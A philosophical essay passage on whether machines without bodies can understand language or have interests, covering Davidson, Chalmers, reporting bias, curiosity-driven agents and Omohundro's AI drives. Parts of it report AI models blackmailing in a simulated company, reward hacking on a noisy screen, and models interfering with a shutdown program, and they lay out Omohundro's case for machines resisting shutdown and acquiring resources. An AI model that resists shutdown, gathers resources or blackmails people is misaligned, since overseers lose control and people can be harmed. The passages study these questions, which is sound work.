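Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, thought that a creature must interact with other creatures, as well as with its surroundings, before it can think about objects. He developed the argument in several essays from 1982 onwards. Suppose a child says "table" whenever there is a table in front of her. The table causes her to say it, but so do the light that reaches her eyes and the pattern it makes on her retinas. Davidson argued that nothing about the child alone determines which of these causes her word is about, because all of them are present every time.

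Suppose a second person also responds to the table and notices how the child responds. The light that reaches him is different, and so is the pattern on his retinas. But if we trace the causes of their responses backwards, the two lines meet at the table, so they are both responding to the table. Davidson called this triangulation. He also thought that to believe something, a creature must have the idea that it could be mistaken, and that it could get this idea only from dealing with another creature whose responses sometimes differed from its own. In the end, he held that this required language.

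The octopus never forms such a triangle, because it responds only to messages about coconuts, not to coconuts themselves. Davidson also discussed Turing's test, objecting that an interrogator who sees only typed answers cannot tell how the machine's words relate to things. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan similarly contrasts a human infant, who learns to speak by interacting with a community and the world they share, with a language model, which at its core only predicts which words are likely to come next.

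Preference training gives a model part of what Davidson required. A person reads what the model has written about tables and marks it right or wrong based on what she knows of them, and the model then changes. She responds both to tables and to the model, and the model responds to her through the training procedure, but it does not respond to any table. A camera could supply the missing response to objects. If a person and a machine can both see a chipped cup, and each takes account of what the other says about it, they are responding to the same object and to each other.

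Davidson would still have asked whether the machine had the concept of being mistaken. This demanding condition led him to deny that dogs and very young children have thoughts in the full sense. Anyone who finds that hard to accept about dogs has reason to doubt the condition, and should not apply it only to machines.

There is more agreement that the past matters. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk just as he did, but he argued that its words would mean nothing, because it had never encountered the things they seemed to be about. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same of an untrained network that by luck had exactly the numerical values of a trained one. They disagree with Davidson about which kinds of history are enough, particularly whether learning from other people's reports is. He could not have ruled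 out such reports entirely, because historians can discuss a fourteenth-century famine that nobody alive witnessed.

Davidson's argument does not require the two creatures to have the same needs. A person who wants to drink from the cup and a machine that never drinks can both respond to the cup.

### The kitten in the gondola

So far, embedding has mostly meant sensing things. In 1963, the American psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on whether a creature must also move itself. They kept most of their ten pairs of kittens in darkness for the first eight to twelve weeks of life. Then, for three hours a day, they put each pair into a drum with vertical stripes on its walls. One kitten walked around in a harness at one end of a pivoted bar, while the other rode in a small gondola at the other end. Whenever the first kitten moved or turned, the apparatus moved the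 gondola in the same way, so both kittens saw much the same things. The kittens spent the rest of the day in the dark with their mothers and littermates.

Held and Hein then tested how the kittens used their eyes. Only the active kittens stretched out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, and only they blinked at an approaching object. Another test used a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. The active kittens always stepped down on the side that looked shallow, while the passive ones chose the two sides about equally often. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the tests too.

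The experiment is popular among philosophers who think that perceiving is a kind of acting. It is good evidence that kittens learn to guide their movements by sight when their own actions change what they see. A network that learns from video is roughly in the position of the kitten in the gondola, because someone else moved the camera. We should therefore expect it to need practice before it can control a robot arm.

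Held and Hein's experiment does not show that a machine must move to understand what it sees. They measured paw movements, blinking and choices about where to step, none of which could reveal whether a passive kitten recognised its mother. The passive kittens' quick recovery suggests that they had missed some practice and had no lasting gap in their understanding. They also had bodies and got as hungry as the others, so the experiment is not evidence about minds without bodily needs. Even the role of movement is open to question. Richard Walk and two colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens that could not walk around still learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars. Held and Hein's passive kittens may have done poorly because they were bored by riding in a gondola past the same stripes for three hours a day.

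### Speakers with something to lose

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and Marek McGann, a psychologist, think this discussion starts from a mistaken picture of language. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), they reject two assumptions behind many claims about language models: that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. They belong to the enactive school in cognitive science, which understands minds through what living beings do to cope with their surroundings. They see language as an activity that people carry on together, and text as an incomplete record of it.

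Birhane and McGann name three features of human language use that models lack: embodiment, participation and precariousness. People speak with their whole bodies, using tone, gesture and posture, and their bodies also give them a reason to speak. Without a body, they argue, a model has no urge or motive to talk, and no interest in talking. People also participate in conversations, adjusting to each other as they talk and together determining what gets said. Precariousness is close to Jonas's point about metabolism, that a living thing has to keep itself going or die. Birhane and McGann extend the idea to conversation, where people can lose friends, standing or a livelihood because of what they say.

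Their main example is algospeak, the coded vocabulary that people use on social media to avoid moderation software. Someone who wants to talk about suicide may write "unalive" for fear that the platform would hide a post containing the usual word. People invented such terms because they had something to say and risked losing their audience. A language model can learn "unalive" from their posts and explain it correctly, but it has never needed the word to get around a platform's rules.

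This is a good account of where new topics and new words come from. It is weaker as an argument about competence, since a model that can explain algospeak is competent about it. Birhane and McGann could reply that explaining a practice is different from taking part in it, but cricket commentators are competent about a game they aren't playing. It is also hard to deny that models participate in some way. A user can tell a chatbot that it has missed the point, the chatbot can try again, and neither could have predicted the resulting conversation.

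Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, finds much better support for the claim that some thinking involves the body than for the claim that all thinking does. Similarly, much human talk depends on gesture and tone, but not all of it does, since two people who have only ever exchanged letters can know each other well. Precariousness is the feature a chatbot most clearly lacks, but it is also the least connected with knowing what words mean. It mainly affects whether a speaker has anything at stake, so it supports the earlier argument about concern more than the claim that machines cannot understand.

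### Which topics could a thinker without senses have?

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, takes the opposite approach and asks how much of a mind would remain without any senses. He defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The philosopher Avicenna described an earlier version of the idea in the eleventh century. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed and floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed.

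Chalmers argues that pure thinkers, which have no senses, are possible. We can conceive of an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what we can conceive of in this way is possible unless something specific rules it out. One candidate is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. He accepts this for concepts such as red but finds it much less plausible for the concept of two. Scientists might still discover that human thinking has a hidden nature that depends on the senses. In that case the machine would be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking" and thinks would be on a par with thinking.

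Arguments from what we can conceive of are never very secure, and Chalmers admits that his is far from conclusive. He also thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses, including bodily senses, would never become able to think. But his argument only has to show that some possible mind could do without senses, and a mind that thinks about arithmetic is a good candidate.

Besides numbers, a pure thinker could think about logic, itself, its own judgements and decisions, causes, laws of nature, chance and truth. It could wonder whether other thinkers exist, or what causes its thoughts. It could speculate about physics, as long as its hypotheses were about structure, for example that three unknown quantities vary together according to a certain law. If it could observe its own thinking, it might develop a small science of how it thinks.

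Chalmers thinks that such a mind could not fully grasp concepts such as red, loud and painful, or bodily actions such as walking, dancing and singing. It could not think "this" or "that" about something in front of it. It could have a mathematical conception of space, though probably not the one we get from seeing and moving, and it might get a concept of time by noticing that its thoughts follow one another. It could not think about water or Barack Obama, because nothing connects it to them, though it could think about whatever fits some abstract description. Food, sex and sport would not be among its topics, and those that remained would be rather like Turing's list of subjects for a machine without a body.

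The result is very different if the pure thinker can exchange text with people. Chalmers calls such a being a pure thinker/talker and considers it a better comparison for language models, though he does not claim that they are examples of it. After reading that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president from 2009, it could think about Obama in much the same way as someone who knows him only from newspapers. If someone told it "That person is hungry", it could ask about that person, even though it had never seen anyone. It would still have only a partial grasp of "red" and "hungry", and researchers can test how far this would show in conversation. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers 2023) adds that some systems already combine language with images and control of a body, which gives them some of the grounding that text alone lacks.

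Chalmers assumes that a pure thinker would be conscious, but he does not explain why it would think about prime numbers rather than something else, or nothing. He quotes the philosopher Catherine Wilson, who described minds that had outlived their bodies as "numb and inert", and he agrees that being a pure thinker would probably not be much fun. Even if a pure thinker did take an interest in things, it would have to work out most of its topics for itself, whereas the thinker/talker would get most of its topics from the people who wrote to it. If those people were two castaways who exchanged only small talk, it would know something about mangoes and nails but hardly anything about bears.

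## The view that human writing is enough to learn about human life

Language models train on a great deal of human writing, including diaries, recipes, letters home from wars and complaints about neighbours. Some people conclude that a machine can learn about human life without a body or bodily needs, because the information is already in the text. On a more ambitious version of this view, a model also picks up what matters to people, and so inherits human interests along with human knowledge.

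### Why prediction rewards a model for representing hunger

The case for this view begins with the training procedure. In an invented passage, a woman called Marta gives the last of the bread to her children on Monday and eats nothing herself. On Wednesday a neighbour puts a bowl of soup on the table and goes to look for a spoon. The next sentence begins with "Marta", and the word after that is "grabbed". The word "hungry" never appears.

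A model that represents Marta as hungry might give "grabbed" a probability of 0.25. A model that does not might give it 0.01, because people who get a bowl of soup usually say thank you or sit down. Using base-2 logarithms, the error is 2 bits for the first model and about 6.6 bits for the second, so training favours the first.

The error falls by 4.6 bits only when the next word is "grabbed". When Marta says thank you instead, the model that gave "grabbed" the higher probability does slightly worse. To see whether representing hunger reduces error on average, suppose that half of all such passages are about someone who has not eaten and half are about someone who has just had lunch, and that "grabbed" comes next in 25% of the first group and 1% of the second. A model that cannot tell the passages apart does best by giving the word a probability of 13% every time. Let *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂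 *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is the average error about whether "grabbed" comes next for a model that gives it its true frequency *p*. Telling the passages apart then reduces the average error by *H*(0.13) − ½[*H*(0.25) + *H*(0.01)], or about 0.11 bits per passage. That is very little, but training text contains billions of places where a person's condition changes what is likely to come next.

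A network could in principle reduce its error by memorising which words tend to follow which, but it would need far fewer associations if it linked causes and effects through a shared internal state. A character may be hungry because of a lost purse, a religious fast or a shipwreck, and may then snap at a friend, feel faint or stare at someone else's plate. With a thousand possible causes and a thousand possible effects, learning every pairing separately would take a million associations. Linking each cause to one shared internal state, and that state to each effect, would take only two thousand. The smaller number is an advantage because a network has a limited number of adjustable values.

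This argument concerns what training rewards, but a network may not find the solution that would reduce its error most. It might rely on cruder cues, such as "bread" and "soup" making "grabbed" slightly more likely no matter who has eaten. The argument also assumes that the text contains enough information about hunger for a network to recover it.

### Working back from text to concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give a reason to accept that assumption. They argue that human concepts generated the text, so a learner can work backwards from the text to the concepts. In the same way, one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced that movement. They also cite the physics research of Norman Packard and his colleagues, who showed in 1980 that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes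 enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several. Another example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

These comparisons make it hard to be confident that text contains too little information, but they do not prove that it contains enough about any particular subject. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that a learner could plausibly infer some properties of what people mean.

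Supporters of this view also use conceptual role theory to explain what a machine could recover from writing. According to this theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. We can imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, and ants that use a scent as a stamp, and no physical feature is common to all of these. Something is a stamp roughly because one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards came along, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them, because they already connected "stamp" to "payment".

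Piantadosi and Hill argue that the connection between a word and what it refers to is only one part of the word's role, and that some words have no such connection. Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut, but people who do not know that water is H₂O could not pick out water by its chemistry either, and they still mean something by "water". In another of their examples, Wilma is a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. Prime numbers and apples seem to have nothing in common, but they make a sensible category as topics of conversation with Wilma. A machine could learn this from a short biography of her.

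*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that the theory applies most naturally to logical words such as "and". From "it is raining" and "it is cold", you can conclude "it is raining and cold", and from that you can conclude either part. Someone who has mastered these rules arguably understands "and" completely, because the word does not refer to anything. But a concept's role can include guiding action as well as reasoning. A large part of the role of "I am hungry" is that the person who thinks it goes to look for food. A model can learn from text that people do this without ever having to look for food itself.

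Piantadosi and Hill accept that models have gaps of this kind. Models lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's choice of words, and they cannot simulate how their own behaviour would change their surroundings. Piantadosi and Hill think these gaps make a model's concepts poorer but not empty. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writing it learned from, which is close to Grindrod's point about copied words. Even if this explains how a model's word "hunger" refers to hunger, it would not give the model anything that guides action as hunger does.

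### What people do not bother to write down

Even if text reflects its writers' concepts, the writers left a great deal out. Gordon and Van Durme's 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* used the term "reporting bias" for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. The phrase "was late" was used of people fifteen times as often as "was on time". Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 had been famous, because its data covered only famous people from that period.

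Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. Writers leave out what readers already know, and they prefer to write about what interests people. Some knowledge, such as the fact that you cannot grab something out of reach, may rarely appear in print because everyone learns it by handling things before they can talk. Marta's story depends on that fact too, since the soup has to be near enough to take.

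Writers often imply facts about human life without stating them. "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep every day, and "both my legs hurt" that they normally have two legs. A program that counts explicit statements would miss these facts, but a network that learns from whole sentences might pick them up.

Early language models managed this only in part. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared three of them with published statistics on how often people do various things in a lifetime. The models' estimates were worse overall than those from raw word counts. They were better for a few everyday actions, including eating and blinking, but exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying. When Shwartz and Choi asked the largest version of GPT-2 what happened after a man turned on a tap, one of its answers was that his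 blood sprayed everywhere. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) likewise argues that reporting bias makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Larger models did better on at least one simple kind of fact, the typical colours of objects. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because yellow bananas are not worth remarking on. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could name typical colours despite this bias. For objects with only one typical colour, such as carrots, the colour written most often before the object's name was correct 44% of the time. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 82% after seeing five examples. Beyond a certain size, larger models gave answers closer to human judgements but no closer to the word counts. Liu and colleagues warn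 that the models may have remembered longer passages that state the colours, and that colour is only one property among many.

More data does not always help, though. People who post a photograph are more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many spectators are standing behind the field. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one very large collection described where things were relative to each other in a way a model could learn from. They tested image-and-text models on questions about position, number, time and what was absent from a picture. The open-source models scored on average 54 percentage points below people unless their training had included data chosen for these skills. Larger models and larger collections did not close the gap, but performance improved when the researchers asked people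 to describe details that captions usually omit.

Several of the models that Kamath and colleagues studied were small or already old, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. The researchers' remedy is more informative because it shows that people can write down much of what they normally leave out. People therefore often omit these things out of habit, and developers can correct for the omissions once they know what is missing. It would be harder to collect what people never notice, such as how they move their tongues while chewing.

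### Do models really represent emotions?

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study identifying patterns of activity inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, explains that the researchers obtained patterns from third-person stories about characters, and that these overlapped with the patterns for whoever was speaking in a conversation. The model represented the other speaker's emotion separately. Related emotions had similar patterns, and the main differences between patterns corresponded roughly to how pleasant an emotion is and how agitated it makes people, two dimensions that psychologists also use to classify human emotions.

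As in the work on Othello-GPT, the researchers altered the patterns while the model was running to see whether its behaviour changed. This is called steering. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a result from a simulated company in which the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and weakened the one for "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

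This is roughly what we would expect from the prediction argument. Desperate people in stories do things that calm people do not, so a network that tracks who is desperate will make better predictions. The result also weakens the objection that a model's concepts affect only its talk, because here the concept of desperation changed what the model did. But this is one study of one model. Zare notes that it had not been peer reviewed, though others have found similar patterns for sentiment and other abstract properties. The study was also about emotions, so it supports the claim about Marta's hunger only by analogy.

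The researchers used the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and left open whether Claude feels anything. Their caution is justified, because a representation can affect behaviour without being a feeling. A novelist's idea of jealousy influences every line she gives to a jealous husband, and if she makes him more desperate, he may turn to blackmail. She might be content the whole time. Steering shows that a model uses something like the novelist's idea, but it cannot show whether the model also feels the emotion, as the husband does.

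The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that even the word "functional" is justified. When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and memory favours whatever is threatening, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They argue that none of this happens in Claude, because the network performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every piece of text. They also point out that brain studies have not found one consistent pattern for each human emotion, so a consistent pattern for fear in a machine looks to them more like knowledge of what the word means. They do not think that emotion requires a biological body or conscious feeling. They think a frightened crowd can have a collective emotion, even though it has no single body, because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

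Goldenberg and Gross's argument about attention is less secure than the rest, because they infer it from how the network is built and report no measurements. A fixed sequence of computations still allows the network to give some earlier words far more weight than others, and researchers could test whether the pattern for fear shifts that weight towards threats. Even if Goldenberg and Gross are right about everything, they would still accept that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, and someone who thinks that writing is enough to learn about human life needs no more than that. The prediction argument doesn't imply that a model would also have acquaintance with fear.

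### Does a model also learn what matters to people?

A machine could know many facts about people and still be tiresome to talk to. If a friend mentions that her mother is in hospital, on the fourth floor, in a ward with blue curtains, we ask about her mother. A machine that asked about the curtains would have failed to see what was relevant, even though it had made no factual mistake.

Heylighen denies that language models have any drives of their own, but he thinks they acquire a sense of relevance from human writing. His argument begins with the frame problem, which is that nobody can examine every possibility before acting. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are around 30⁶⁰ possible games, or 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. An animal copes because its values act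 as a filter, so that it notices dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the rest.

A language model has no such values, but it still considers only the answers that would plausibly come next. Heylighen argues that plausibility already reflects what the writers of the training text cared about, since they chose what to mention and what to say about it. Developers reinforce this effect when they reward answers that people like. On this account, the model can focus on the mother because people who write about hospital visits do, even though her health makes no difference to the model.

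Heylighen's further conclusion, that models will give ethical answers by default, is harder to accept. He argues that authors usually write what their readers find morally acceptable, and that the texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans to commit murder or steal property. But crime novels are full of such plans, and "murdered" was nearly four times as common as "breathed" in Gordon and Van Durme's counts. Novelists usually condemn the murderer in the end, but a model that learns from their novels also learns how he carried out the murder. It most reliably learns that murder matters to people, which is different from adopting the value that murder is wrong.

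Conversation depends mainly on a sense of what matters to people. Because of reporting bias, people write about murder more often than breathing, which misrepresents how they spend their time but is a fairly accurate record of what they like to read about. A model that mentioned things as often as they happen would have to bring up breathing constantly. Writing may therefore be a better source for learning what interests people than for learning what their days are like.

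Human writing records the interests of people who write and what they choose to write about. Gordon and Van Durme observe that this bias varies with the kind of text, so sports pages report far more matches than crimes. Infants write nothing, and people who work fourteen hours a day write very little. Most people who starved to death left no account of it, so a model learns about famine largely from survivors, officials and novelists. More text would not correct this unless it came from different people.

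Even if everyone wrote, someone could object that the interests would belong to the writers and not to the machine. People also get their interests from others, but a girl whose father takes her fishing may come to love it or find it unbearably dull, and her own reaction determines whether she carries on. A model learns both from anglers and from people who are bored by hearing about fishing, and it has to predict what each would write. The task of prediction gives it no reason to side with either.

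Further training can make a model take one side consistently. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found that models trained on statements about what "I" referred to, none of which expressed a preference, became more likely to protect whatever those statements identified as the self. Developers could presumably train a model to present itself as an angler in a similar way, and it would then steer conversations towards trout. But they could just as easily have made it a stamp collector, and the model would have had no more reason to object to stamps than it had to prefer trout.

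## The view that a machine could have interests from another source

A model that developers can turn into either an angler or a stamp collector has no interests of its own in any strong sense. To have some, it would need something in the way it works that draws it to one subject more than another. According to Heylighen, the drive to survive does this for animals. Computer scientists have proposed other sources of interest. A machine might turn to whatever it is learning from fastest, or it might have to pay attention to many things to reach a goal someone gave it. It might also face problems that every thinker faces, and so arrive at some of the same ideas.

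### Interest as a learning curve

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that something interests a learner for as long as the learner is getting better at predicting it. A learner that can predict something well can also store it compactly, so he measures progress in bits. The machine gets a reward in proportion to how much shorter its description of its past observations has become. A simpler version rewards the drop in prediction error:

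reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose a machine can watch either of two screens and is rewarded by the amount its error falls. Its error on each screen starts at 0.9. One screen shows random noise, so the error stays at 0.9 however long the machine studies it, and the reward is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The other shows a complicated pattern that the machine can learn. After some study the error falls to 0.4, and the reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A machine that learns to seek reward will go back to the pattern. If more study only lowers the error from 0.4 to 0.3, the reward is 0.1, and once there is nothing left to learn, the pattern gives no more reward than the noise.

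Schmidhuber identifies this last stage with boredom. He thinks that total darkness and white noise are boring for the same reason, although one is perfectly predictable and the other entirely unpredictable. Likewise, people do not want to hear a song they have just heard ten times in a row, or one whose rhythm and harmonies are completely strange to them. He distinguishes the reward from learning progress from the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day. The bath is pleasant only to a creature with a temperature to maintain, whereas a machine could make learning progress without any such bodily need.

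What is interesting also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random, and a learner that only counts which digits tend to follow which will never do better than guessing. But a short program can generate all of them, so a learner that could discover programs could make a lot of progress. A person and a machine with different abilities might therefore find different things interesting even if they had seen the same things.

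Schmidhuber applies his principle to babies, pure mathematicians, composers and comedians. When he learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned foolishly each time he made progress. There is also some experimental evidence about people. In a study published in 2021, Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose freely among learning tasks, and the models that best predicted the choices included how fast each person was improving. That study motivated *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which uses learning progress to reward machines.

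Learning progress explains an interest in number theory more directly than the need to survive does, but it is less convincing as a theory of all interest. Most people could get better at predicting buses by memorizing a timetable, but few would enjoy it. Learning progress might explain curiosity, but it doesn't explain why we ask about a friend's mother in hospital, which we do out of concern rather than to improve our predictions.

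### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious machine, in 1990, was rewarded for error itself, because he assumed that a learner would improve wherever its error was high. In the two-screen example, however, such a machine would receive 0.9 from the noise every time, while its reward from the pattern would fall as it learned, so it would end up watching the noise. Schmidhuber corrected this in 1991 by rewarding improvement, but many later researchers went back to rewarding error, which is easier to measure.

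The difficulty is now called the noisy-television problem. Deepak Pathak and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), imagined an agent (a program that chooses actions) watching leaves move in a breeze. If it earned a reward for every pixel it failed to predict, it would stay curious about the leaves forever.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) showed that such agents can do well but can also get stuck. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, and rewarded them only for surprise, not for their score. One version of the method still collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and one agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies eventually became so long that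 the software running the game broke down.

Then the researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent received an extra reward for reaching a particular room, but the television drastically slowed its learning. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the room consistently.

Rewarding progress avoids this trap, but progress is difficult to measure from one moment to the next. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half of the grid always displayed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half displayed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent could predict the fixed patterns. An agent that knew nothing about the patterns and guessed halfway between black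 and white for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07.

The agent that earned rewards for raw error finished with an error of 7.11, so it had learned essentially nothing about the fixed patterns. An agent rewarded for the drop in error after each step reached 2.94, but an agent that wandered at random did better, at 2.35. The drop after a single step is an unreliable sign of whether a learner is improving. Bhaskara and Wang therefore trained a second network to estimate how much error would remain in each cell however long the agent studied it, and rewarded only the error above that level. This brought the final error down to 1.86. Their grid is a very simple world, and they have not yet tried the method in a complex one.

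### Is this interest or only a training signal?

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the noisy television as reward hacking, which means collecting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. That purpose belongs to the designers, who wanted the agent to explore, so one could object that the agent itself has no interest in the screen. Engineers compute a number, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. This would explain why the agent stays at the screen without assuming that it wants to know anything.

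One could describe human curiosity in much the same way. Natural selection gave people chemical signals in the brain that reinforce some kinds of exploration. If reinforcement were enough to show that a machine had no interests, it would show the same about people. The memory and behavior that accompany the reinforcement matter more. Someone with an interest in prime numbers remembers where she left off, gives up other things to go back to them, and brings them up at dinner. The agent in the maze does hardly any of this. It attends to the screen, which is part of having an interest, but it can't ask about the screen and has very few other things to give up for it. An engineer could add a longer memory and competing projects without giving the machine bodily needs.

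Predicting text does not give a language model even the agent's limited kind of curiosity. Schmidhuber observes that ordinary learning from data analyses the data but does not choose it. Developers decide what a language model reads in training, and it gets no extra reward for the passages it learns most from. Training also ends before most conversations begin. A model's predictions usually improve during a conversation because it has more text to go on, but ordinary use does not reward it for steering towards subjects where they improve quickly.

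Developers could build a model that got such a reward. Its topics might be quite human, because learning progress depends on what a learner encounters. A stationary machine with access to libraries and people would soon learn everything about its power supply, but it would take much longer to learn why a hungry woman gives her bread away. Burda and colleagues' results suggest that curious agents often do well at video games because designers arrange games to keep a curious player supplied with new things. People presumably arrange novels and lectures for a similar purpose.

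### Wanting to survive for the sake of a goal

The agents in these games also learned to stay alive, although nobody rewarded them for it. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that a game was over, so dying just sent the agents back to the start. They had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so they learned to avoid dying because it led to nothing new. On the survival account, curiosity exists because it helps creatures stay alive, whereas these agents stayed alive because doing so led to something new.

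Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to protect itself and gather resources. He thought that unless its designers took special care, even a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would resist being turned off, because it couldn't win games while it was off.

Suppose, for example, that a machine's only goal is to prove theorems, and that it proves ten a day. If there is a one in five chance that someone will switch it off halfway through the year, its expected loss that year is 0.2 × 1,825 = 365 theorems, or about five weeks of work. Any precaution that removes the risk and takes less time than that will, on average, leave it with more theorems. More computers would also let it prove more theorems, so it has a reason to acquire them, along with the money and electricity to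 run them.

If Omohundro is right, a machine that began with no needs could still have reasons to follow a wide range of human affairs. The theorem prover should find out what electricity costs, whether its owner is short of money, and what the law permits. It would follow these subjects as someone with washing on the line follows the weather forecast, and would drop them once they stopped affecting its theorems. People have many interests of this kind, but someone who had no others would be tiresome to talk to.

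Boden objected that Omohundro had assumed that a machine could care about its own preservation. When people asked whether robots would take over, she answered that "they certainly won't want to" (quoted in The New York Times, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*, 2025).

But a system could make Omohundro's calculation without caring about anything. It would only have to compare the likely results of its actions and choose the action that leads to the most theorems. The blog post *meh bots* (2018) describes a self-driving car that is meant to avoid collisions and might decide to force everyone else off the road. The car would not have to care about anything to do this. Boden's reply therefore does little to show that such machines would be safe. It is a better reply to the claim that they would have interests, because a system could track electricity prices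 without being curious about them, just as a thermostat tracks the temperature.

*meh bots* suggests that human motives are special because people can imagine the future. A person can picture a situation unrelated to her present circumstances, decide that she likes it, and start working towards it. A machine that could compare imagined futures would have part of this ability. It would also need a basis for preferring one future to another, and a goal someone else gave it might not be enough.

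Heylighen rejects Omohundro's argument for a different reason. He thinks it assumes a machine with one overriding goal, and that no such machine could cope with the real world. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and countless other things, find a response to each, and then work out how the responses affected one another. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust. No computer could finish the task. People manage because they have many values, often inconsistent, and different circumstances activate different ones. He argues that language models pick up a similar mixture from human writing.

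This is a good argument that a machine could not plan for everything, but self-protection does not require that. A chess player cannot examine every possible continuation, but she still notices an attack on her queen. There is also some evidence against Heylighen's claim that an AI system would do nothing to keep itself running. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some language models, while working through mathematics problems, had interfered with a program that was about to shut down their computer. This resembles what Omohundro predicted. However, the models had learned from many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so they may have been imitating those stories.

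Heylighen's alternative is the more promising account of what would make a machine good company. A paperclip maximiser would eventually bring every conversation back to paperclips. A machine with many partly conflicting values could take up a subject for its own sake and drop it when another became more pressing, as people do. Heylighen does not draw this conclusion, because he regards a model's values as borrowed from its users and its training text.

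### Would aliens count?

In a 1985 essay, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that we could converse with intelligent aliens, provided they wanted to cooperate, because they would think like us in important ways. He reasoned that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it has to represent objects, causes and goals economically and remember the procedures that worked.

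Minsky also argued that some ideas are almost impossible to miss, because no others are both as simple and as useful. He and his student Daniel Bobrow once examined the first few thousand of the simple abstract computers that Turing defined in 1936. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most repeated the same steps endlessly. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly adding one symbol to a string. Minsky concluded that any evolving intelligence would eventually discover arithmetic.

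The philosopher Nicholas Rescher took a very different view in an essay of the same year. He held that a science is the product of its makers' senses, surroundings and needs, and that creatures who differed from us in these respects would ask different questions. He imagined something like jellyfish in a soupy sea with few solid objects. They might compare amounts without using numbers, and their geometry might describe how things are connected instead of how large they are. Such creatures might never have had a reason to develop our physics, though they wouldn't necessarily reject it.

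Minsky's experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Turing's abstract computers already work with separate symbols on a tape. It is not very surprising that a machine handling separate things would discover counting, and Rescher's sea has no separate things. But Rescher has to explain why his creatures would never need to count one another or their young.

A stationary machine is a much less extreme case than either philosopher's aliens, since people built it and it learned from their writing. It also has the limitations Minsky described. A language model can take in only so much text at a time and has to select what to include in an answer. People often talk about having too much to read and too little time, and the machine has a version of the same problem, whether or not the problem bothers it.

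### Mathematics without a body

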